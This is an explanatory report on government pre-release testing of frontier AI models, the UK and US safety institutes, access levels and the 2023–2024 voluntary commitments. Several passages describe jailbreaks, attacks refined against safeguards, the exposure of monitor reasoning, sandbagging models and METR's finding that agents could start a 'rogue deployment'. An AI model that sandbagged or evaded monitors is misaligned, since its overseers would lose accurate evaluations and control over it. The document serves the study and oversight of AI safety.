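# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and the role of national AI safety institutes

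## What sharing an unreleased model with a government involves

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to use and test an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have granted governments this access, mostly through two new state bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed in autumn 2026. Their testers look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and for ways around the developers' safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that housed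 CAISI.

The models in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

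Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that the model consists of. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer also adds two main kinds of safeguards: further training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters, or classifiers, that read requests and answers and block some of them. An evaluation is a planned test of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Evaluations increasingly test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. This makes testing more important, because an agent with a command line can carry out an attack that a chatbot could only describe.

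### From training to public release

Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the developer keeps adjusting the model for some time afterwards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that frontier developers first use their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The developer may then give the model a limited release to selected customers or trusted partners, for example so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Public release comes last, and a developer may decide against it.

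"Before deployment" can therefore mean several different dates. NIST uses the phrase for tests done before a model is publicly available. Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once anyone inside or outside the company can put it to economically relevant use. On their definition, a government test in the last weeks before a public launch usually comes after deployment. The joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 followed the usual timing. The two institutes had the model for what NIST calls a "limited period" and gave OpenAI their findings before the public release.

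A test shortly before public release is well timed to address misuse by outsiders, but it comes late if the concern is that someone will steal the weights or that agents will act against instructions on the company's own machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from such agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a private evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for the exercise. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents in internal use could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" without human knowledge. Some developers have begun to require a test before internal use. OpenAI, for example, introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before it allowed broader internal use of its Astra model.

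Early testing has its own drawback, because the model keeps changing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the version testers receive 20 working days before launch may differ too much from the one customers eventually get. Changes also continue after launch, and Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer updates the model and the software around it. Some arrangements allow for this by running past the release date. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of two products that summer.

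### Kinds of access

In the most limited form of access, which security researchers call black-box access, the tester sends requests through the ordinary interface and reads the answers but can't see how the model produces them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because the tester at least examines the actual system and sees how it would behave in practice. The developer risks little because it shares no technical details.

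*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method is limited because there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. By then, such tests had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

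When a protected model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could do so without its safeguards. Testers can find out by using a version with reduced safeguards. The least restricted version, which developers call "helpful-only", answers any request, however harmful. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models of this kind. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a series of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, that let testers develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer of protection. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

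The developer risks giving a dishonest tester, or a thief who stole a tester's login, a capable assistant that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Test results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that its testers had tools and information that a real attacker would lack, so a weakness they found in the safeguards may be much harder for anyone else to find.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers can let testers read it in raw form. This helps testers tell whether a model cannot do a task or has declined or misread it. It can also expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. OpenAI gave several private assessors this access for that purpose, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers can rely on the text only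 to the extent that it faithfully reflects the process that produced the answer. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning as black-box access because it exposes none of the model's internal numbers, and the risk to the developer is therefore modest. The reasoning of a safety monitor, which AISI received from OpenAI, is more sensitive because an attacker who obtained it would learn what the monitor looks for.

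Permission to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses, gives deeper access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt would have revealed. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, or whose weights the developer intends to publish. Casper and colleagues classed fine-tuning as white-box access in 2024. Charnock and colleagues now place basic fine-tuning on custom data in a middle category called grey-box access, along with access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Those probabilities make estimates more precise for the same number of trials, but a skilled tester can also use them to infer details of the model's size and architecture. Fine-tuning also risks leaking the tester's training data or bypass methods, and it requires equipment that few outsiders own. To find out how dangerous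 a malicious user could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the method.

Testers can learn things from documents and conversations with staff that they could not learn by querying the model. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It can include the topics in the training data, the hidden instructions the model receives in use, the developer's own test results and the design of its filters. Brundage and colleagues add incident reports, board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with employees. Anthropic gave government testers its safeguard designs, its list of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, and at critical times the two sides were in daily contact. This let the testers target likely weak points instead of, in Anthropic's words, "searching blindly for weaknesses".

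Such papers also let an outsider check the developer's claims, though the check can be limited. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which gave METR much less to check than the results themselves would have. Sharing exposes the developer commercially as well as technically, because an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

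Full access to the weights, called white-box access, allows the most thorough tests. Testers can examine the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it runs, for signs of deception or hidden ability. They can also compute which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, which black-box testers have to find by trial and error. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from models with published weights. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. This is because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the product itself and could strip out its safeguards.

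A tester does not strictly need a copy of the model, however. Casper and colleagues proposed "de facto" white-box access, in which the tester runs any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic and AISI have tried a related technique, a sealed computing environment that protects both the model and the test questions, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small, non-production systems. Charnock and colleagues think the companies could provide grey-box access now, and would reserve white-box access for cases where a release decision depends on the result.

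Classified testing is defined by who tests the model and where, and the testers may have only the ordinary interface. They can, however, check the model's answers against secret information. Judging whether a model's account of a weapon design is dangerously correct requires knowing the correct design, which is often secret. Anthropic sought this kind of check when it worked with the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories. The latest US agreements provide for classified testing and for evaluators from across the government. The developer may never learn exactly what the testers found, which makes any fault harder to fix. If the model has to run on government machines, the developer must also trust the government's security.

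### What a failed test proves

A single success can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, at least under the conditions of the test. Failures are much harder to read. Suppose a tester sets a model a dangerous task 10 times and it fails every time. Let *p* be its true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed in the very long run. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

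*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds about once in four attempts would still fail 10 times in a row about one time in twenty. At a true success rate of 5%, 10 straight failures are the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 60%. After 100 straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate drops to about 3%. If the failures continue, the bound stays close to three divided by the number of attempts.

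| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the true success rate | Cost at $10 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 30 | 10% | $300 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $10,000 |

The price in the last column is the average for one long attempt at a cyber task, as reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The most expensive attempts cost almost $60. These sums are small for a single task, but an evaluation has many tasks, and each needs its own repeats. A bound of 3% is not obviously reassuring, because if the true rate were that high, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. AISI has released a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money by avoiding unnecessary repeats, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for a given level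 of precision.

A test result holds only for the conditions of the test. If the model failed because the tester worded the task badly, left out a necessary tool or stopped each attempt too soon, then 100 failed attempts all repeat the same mistake, and the true bound on the model's ability is unknown. Elicitation means removing such obstacles, through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, so that the model shows its full ability. It is slow, skilled work, and the result depends on who does it.

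Computing budget is the best-measured part of sharing a model. Testers cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on one attempt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In one long simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed four times in five on tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to 14 hours.

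A score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out is therefore a lower bound on ability. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can by running code. This is true of cyber attacks, which are among the first capabilities that governments want tested.

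Short testing periods limit what evaluators can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out what its signatories must provide to outside evaluators, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that broke, and tend to find only the obvious problems. Testers may also overstate a danger if they have no time to check their results. If a short test finds no evidence of an ability, an honest report has to say so and state how much time, what form of access and what budget the testers had.

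### Promise, memorandum, contract and law

Developers have mostly given access voluntarily, under arrangements that vary considerably in strength. The weakest is a public promise. Anthropic, for instance, has a page of voluntary commitments that lists AISI, CAISI and METR among the bodies that have tested its models. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against such a promise and object if it falls short, but the company can change the promise.

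A memorandum of understanding is a signed agreement that sets out who will send what to whom. Breaking it would be embarrassing, but it normally has no legal force. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, in memoranda signed that year, to give the US institute access to new models before and after public release. OpenAI describes its own agreements with the two institutes as voluntary.

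A contract is enforceable in court, so it matters which side has the duties. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with private assessors. The assessor may use its work for research and academic publication only if OpenAI first reviews and approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract itself. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and makes no payment conditional on the result. The confidentiality and approval clauses strongly protect the company's secrets, and without them it would share hardly any. The published terms give the assessor no right to access the next model.

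Developers can choose whether to share an unreleased model with a government unless the law requires it, and not every legal duty does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain, and signatories to the EU code commit to do the same. A company can meet a duty to report with evidence it gathered itself. Some other laws and bills aim to make developers let government testers examine the model directly.

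### Institutes, regulators and auditors

An AI safety institute usually has no power to block a model's release, whereas a regulator can forbid the sale of a product. The United States, for example, barred companies from selling medicines without approval after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. An institute tests models, does research, and reports its findings to the developer and its own government. AISI says its safeguard testing is meant to improve governments' understanding of the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". If an institute finds something alarming a week before launch, the company decides whether to delay, unless another part of the government has the power to step in and uses it.

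Developers will more readily show their models' known weaknesses to an institute that has no power to punish them, and much of the deeper access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2025 grew out of repeated, informal work of this kind. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has reason to avoid antagonizing them, and being part of the state does not make it independent of politics. Officials at the US institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), recently received requests to report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

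A private auditor is a third kind of body, a firm or non-profit that examines a company and reports its findings. Brundage and colleagues would give most of the work to such auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that a state that both regulates and audits AI holds too much power. They would still have governments set the minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They roughly estimate that a basic audit would take from several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000.

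The problem with outside audits is that the company being audited may choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That objection overlooks the national AI safety institutes, which don't depend on fees from the companies they test, although they do need the companies' consent to access their models.

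## The company promises of 2023 and 2024, and whether they were kept

AI companies first agreed to government testing before any AI safety institute existed. On 12 June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Governments obtained three more sets of promises, at the White House in July 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit that November and in Seoul in May 2024. In spring 2024 a dispute broke out over whether several developers had broken their promises to the UK. The dispute was mainly about how much they had promised.

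### June and July 2023

Sunak announced the access for a new taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on safety research and became the UK institute five months later. He said the access would help build better evaluations and improve understanding of the models' opportunities and risks. Because the promise was for "early or priority access", the companies had a lot of room in how to keep it. Early access suggests a model that the public does not have yet, but a company could give priority access to one already on sale, for example by raising the taskforce's usage limits. Sunak did not mention release dates. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

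Turning the phrase into working agreements was slow. In evidence published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs on 8 November that the government was still negotiating the documents with all three companies, and that commercial, security and intellectual-property concerns made them "hugely complex". The government had obtained "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the testers' questions in any future model. It had not asked for model weights.

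On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, for every major public release within scope. The testing would cover biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, as well as a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to publish their safety evaluations of each significant new model.

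These commitments did not give governments access to models before release. The companies would use "independent domain experts" for red-teaming, but they could choose the experts themselves. They would engage with governments only "as appropriate". A company that hired private testers and published a report at launch would have kept its word. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

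The scope was also narrow. The July text's model-specific promises applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a new model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 without surpassing it. Eight more companies signed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which brought in many more releases. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

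### The Bletchley statement

The UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and nine companies met in a smaller session to discuss testing. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China attended the wider summit but not this session. Clifford explained that the organisers wanted to discuss the testing, which he called "quite intrusive", among countries with long-standing security cooperation.

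The result was a chair's statement, a summary that the UK published as host under the title *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which a government could fulfil by ensuring that a private auditor did the work. The statement does not oblige any company to give a model to a government, and it sets no deadline for access, minimum testing period or procedure for a bad result.

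Politicians described something firmer than the statement did. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had. Hansard's official record of the debate a week later, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), shows that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs the government had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment", although the word "Government-led" does not appear in the statement.

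Clifford gave the most detailed account. He told the committee that all nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on testing their next models before release. The written statement had left open how much access testers would get. Asked about this, Clifford said there was agreement that governments should be able to test a model in every form in which the public would get it. For a chatbot, access through a chat window would be enough. If customers could fine-tune the model, testers should be able to fine-tune it too, and if the company meant to publish the weights, the testing should be done on the full model. But he told the MPs that the agreement was "non-binding" and that in theory the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

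The government's language was softer in a later debate. Hansard records a government speaker telling Parliament that the companies at Bletchley had accepted, as a "principle", that states should have some part in testing the most advanced models. That is close to what the statement contains.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit. The 16 included all nine Bletchley companies and, for the first time, companies from South Korea (Naver and Samsung), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu.ai). More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

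Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required the framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not stay below them committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was the first of the four promises to deal with what happens after a bad result. But each company would set its own thresholds, measure the risks and judge whether its precautions were enough.

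Governments had a smaller part. Companies were expected to consider the results of outside evaluations, including any by their home governments, "as appropriate". They were also expected to share with those governments, again "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish. They had to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, but a company could satisfy that clause by saying that no government did. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI is the United States. It gives the UK institute no particular claim on their models.

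| Promise | Companies | What governments would get | Models covered | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2023 | 3 | "Early or priority access" for the UK | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Information, "as appropriate" | Those beyond the industry frontier; from September, beyond the company's own best | Company publishes its evaluations |
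| Bletchley, November 2023 | 9 | Collaboration on testing before and after deployment | The "next generation" | Not specified |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later more | A possible role in evaluation; sensitive details "as appropriate" | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | No deployment if the company cannot keep risk below its own threshold |

### The dispute of spring 2024

The institute's first task was to be ready for the models that developers expected to release in 2024. By February, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing it to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The companies were still asking about these basic terms three months after the "landmark agreement".

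On 17 April Greg Clark, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had been given the new models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), she replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement, but that, for commercial reasons, she could not name them. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not.

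The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, relayed the companies' explanations in its newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. People at other developers worried that testing would leak trade secrets or delay their launches.

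The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, addressed the reports. The MPs said they did not know whether the reports were accurate. If they were, the MPs wrote, the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission, and any refusal would be a "contravention of the reported agreement" at Bletchley. They asked the government to name every developer that had refused, and to disclose which models the institute had tested and whether the developers had made changes. By then the institute had published results for five models, all already public. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

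Some readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted that the companies had made a promise. One suspected that the agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing, which was "devoid of specific commitments". Another replied that the companies had not denied making a promise when journalists asked, and thought they had probably broken the spirit of a verbal understanding. The newsletter's writer then revised its opening to describe the evidence more carefully. The number of companies was also uncertain. Clifford had counted nine, while Computer Weekly wrote that four had agreed to open their systems.

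Meta has the strongest case on the wording. It was not one of the three companies in Sunak's June announcement, and at Bletchley it joined only in a general recognition that testing mattered. Its point about nationality also has some basis in the statement, which describes governments' role in evaluating models "developed within their countries". But the same passage preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy their models, so it does not rule out British tests. Whether Meta had to obey British regulations was irrelevant, since the UK was relying on a voluntary agreement.

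Anthropic and OpenAI are in a weaker position. Sunak had said publicly that they would give early or priority access, and Clifford, who had helped to arrange the Bletchley summit, gave an account of what they then agreed there. Clark said that testing was difficult, but did not dispute that Anthropic had agreed to it. However, the access agreements were still unfinished in November, and priority access to Claude 3 after its release would have met the literal terms of the June announcement. Judging by the published texts, no company clearly broke a written promise. But Anthropic and OpenAI apparently fell short of what ministers had said they agreed to, and ministers had presented an unfinished negotiation as a settled agreement.

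Access improved. AISI later reported that it had conducted "several pre-deployment tests", and Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. By October 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 models, some before and some after deployment, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling MPs in 2026 that the UK institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before deployment, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. Engagement may mean less than a test, however. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have shared models before deployment. It does not name Meta or xAI, which were both at Bletchley.

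### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on any of these promises. The researchers divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence, published by the company by the end of 2024, that it had met each indicator, and awarded one point or none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

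The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Security for model weights had the lowest average of any commitment. Wang and colleagues report that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but their company scores fit only the 17% figure.

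Sharing information with governments was among the points companies earned least often. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through their agreements with the US institute. The researchers did not count sales to government or testimony to Congress. They also did not count membership of the US institute's consortium, a large group that all 16 companies had joined, because they found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information.

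This result seems to conflict with the reports of April 2024. Google got no point for sharing with governments, although its subsidiary was the only developer said to have given the UK early access. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had reportedly withheld their models from the UK, got one each. This is partly because the two companies signed their US agreements four months after the Politico article. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from the method, as Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and counted only what a company had disclosed about itself. They acknowledge that a company could have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, and that only one of the commitments required publication.

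High scores can also mislead. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had the best average, 92%, but half the companies made no models of that kind and received the points automatically. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because the researchers had no comparable group of companies that had not signed. The early signatories may already have been doing most of what the White House asked. In an earlier, less formal check, which Wang and colleagues summarise, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their commitments after a year, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information.

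### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

The British government's main argument for the voluntary promises was speed. Donelan told MPs in November 2023, according to Hansard, that a law would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months. Sunak accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary eventually, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported, but he wanted to move quickly without them. Yet when the six months had passed, if Politico was right, only one major developer had given the institute access to an unreleased model. Still, Donelan's estimate of a year for legislation now looks optimistic, since the UK had no law requiring such tests even in August 2026. If the institute had waited for one, it would have missed the 30 or more models it had tested by autumn 2025.

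Voluntary promises are also flexible. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different ways of meeting them, pursue aims other than avoiding legal liability, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is useful while the science is young. Hersey (2025) reports in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that in March 2025 the UK institute's director did not expect mature standards soon, because developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. But companies, governments and the public may each read the same promise differently. Two trained scorers working from the same documents disagreed about a quarter of the time, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to vague wording. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilment and require a public progress report,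 for example after six months. Clearer drafting could partly address the lack of a common standard, but without a law companies could still decline to sign.

A third argument is that testing works best when developers want it. The institute's director said that companies shared their models because they wanted to know about dangers in their own software. That motive gives them a reason to cooperate fully, whereas a legal duty might produce only the minimum. But the motive is weakest when a test threatens a profitable launch. Clifford had told MPs that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and that the next release would face heavy commercial pressure because each month of testing would keep the model from customers.

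Critics object most to the lack of any sanction. Matt Rodda, speaking for the Labour opposition in the November 2023 debate, asked how the government would compel a new company to join the scheme, and what would stop an existing member from leaving. Donelan answered that the agreement was a start and that legislation would eventually follow. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, supported the summit but warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023). Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can give the impression of action when a company has changed nothing.

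Defenders can answer that embarrassment is also a sanction. The 2024 dispute gives them some support, because journalists and MPs named the companies and most of those companies later gave more access, though it is impossible to tell how much the criticism caused the change. Embarrassment also depends on people knowing who has refused, and Donelan would not tell Parliament which models the institute had tested. A government that relies on reputation to enforce a promise needs to publish at least the names of the developers that keep it, even if the test results stay secret. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the voluntary system but declined to rule out making the tests compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

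## The UK AI Security Institute: founding, functions and powers

The voluntary system that Narayan defended in August 2026 relies on AISI, which has no legal power over developers. AISI's influence depends on its expertise and on developers' willingness to cooperate.

### From taskforce to institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to Sunak's 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that "was surprising even to them".

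The taskforce had three jobs: testing and researching advanced AI, looking for new uses of AI in the public sector, and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government gave the first job to a permanent AI Safety Institute and left the other two with policy officials, so the testers no longer had to promote the technology. The taskforce's researchers formed the core of the institute, and Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair.

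The taskforce became the institute in November 2023, on the day the government published the founding paper. Some accounts date the institute to 2024, perhaps because its first public products appeared that year. They included its testing software, its first published test results and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety.

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and his government abolished the department. Responsibility for AI policy and "engagement with" the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

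The same reorganisation created a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, to pursue economic growth. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would also advise the new taskforce on security. A senior member of the institute therefore now has a role in the growth work that the government had separated from testing three years earlier.

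### Budget, staff and pay

The founding paper promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. By June 2026, AISI put its funding at £66 million a year. It also reported having more than £15 million for research grants, as well as priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

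The autumn 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and some of it may go to the institute. But the money has to pay for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share could be small.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from the industry it examines. Leung used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff come from Downing Street and the national security services. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in June 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and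 Nate Burnikell, now run the institute.

The institute pays less than private companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. Part of the attraction is the work itself, and the institute advertises its "priority access to top models" when recruiting. If developers stopped sharing models, the institute would probably find both testing and hiring harder.

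### What the institute does

The founding paper gave the institute three core functions: evaluating advanced AI, doing basic safety research and passing on information. The institute's current website describes four, because it treats informing policymakers and collaborating with allied countries as separate tasks.

The government chose four subjects for its early tests. Testers would measure abilities that could help someone commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign or obtain a weapon. They would study models' effects on society, such as manipulation and discrimination. They would test models' safeguards by attacking them. They would also look for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as models deceiving their operators or copying themselves, and possibly for the ability to build more powerful AI.

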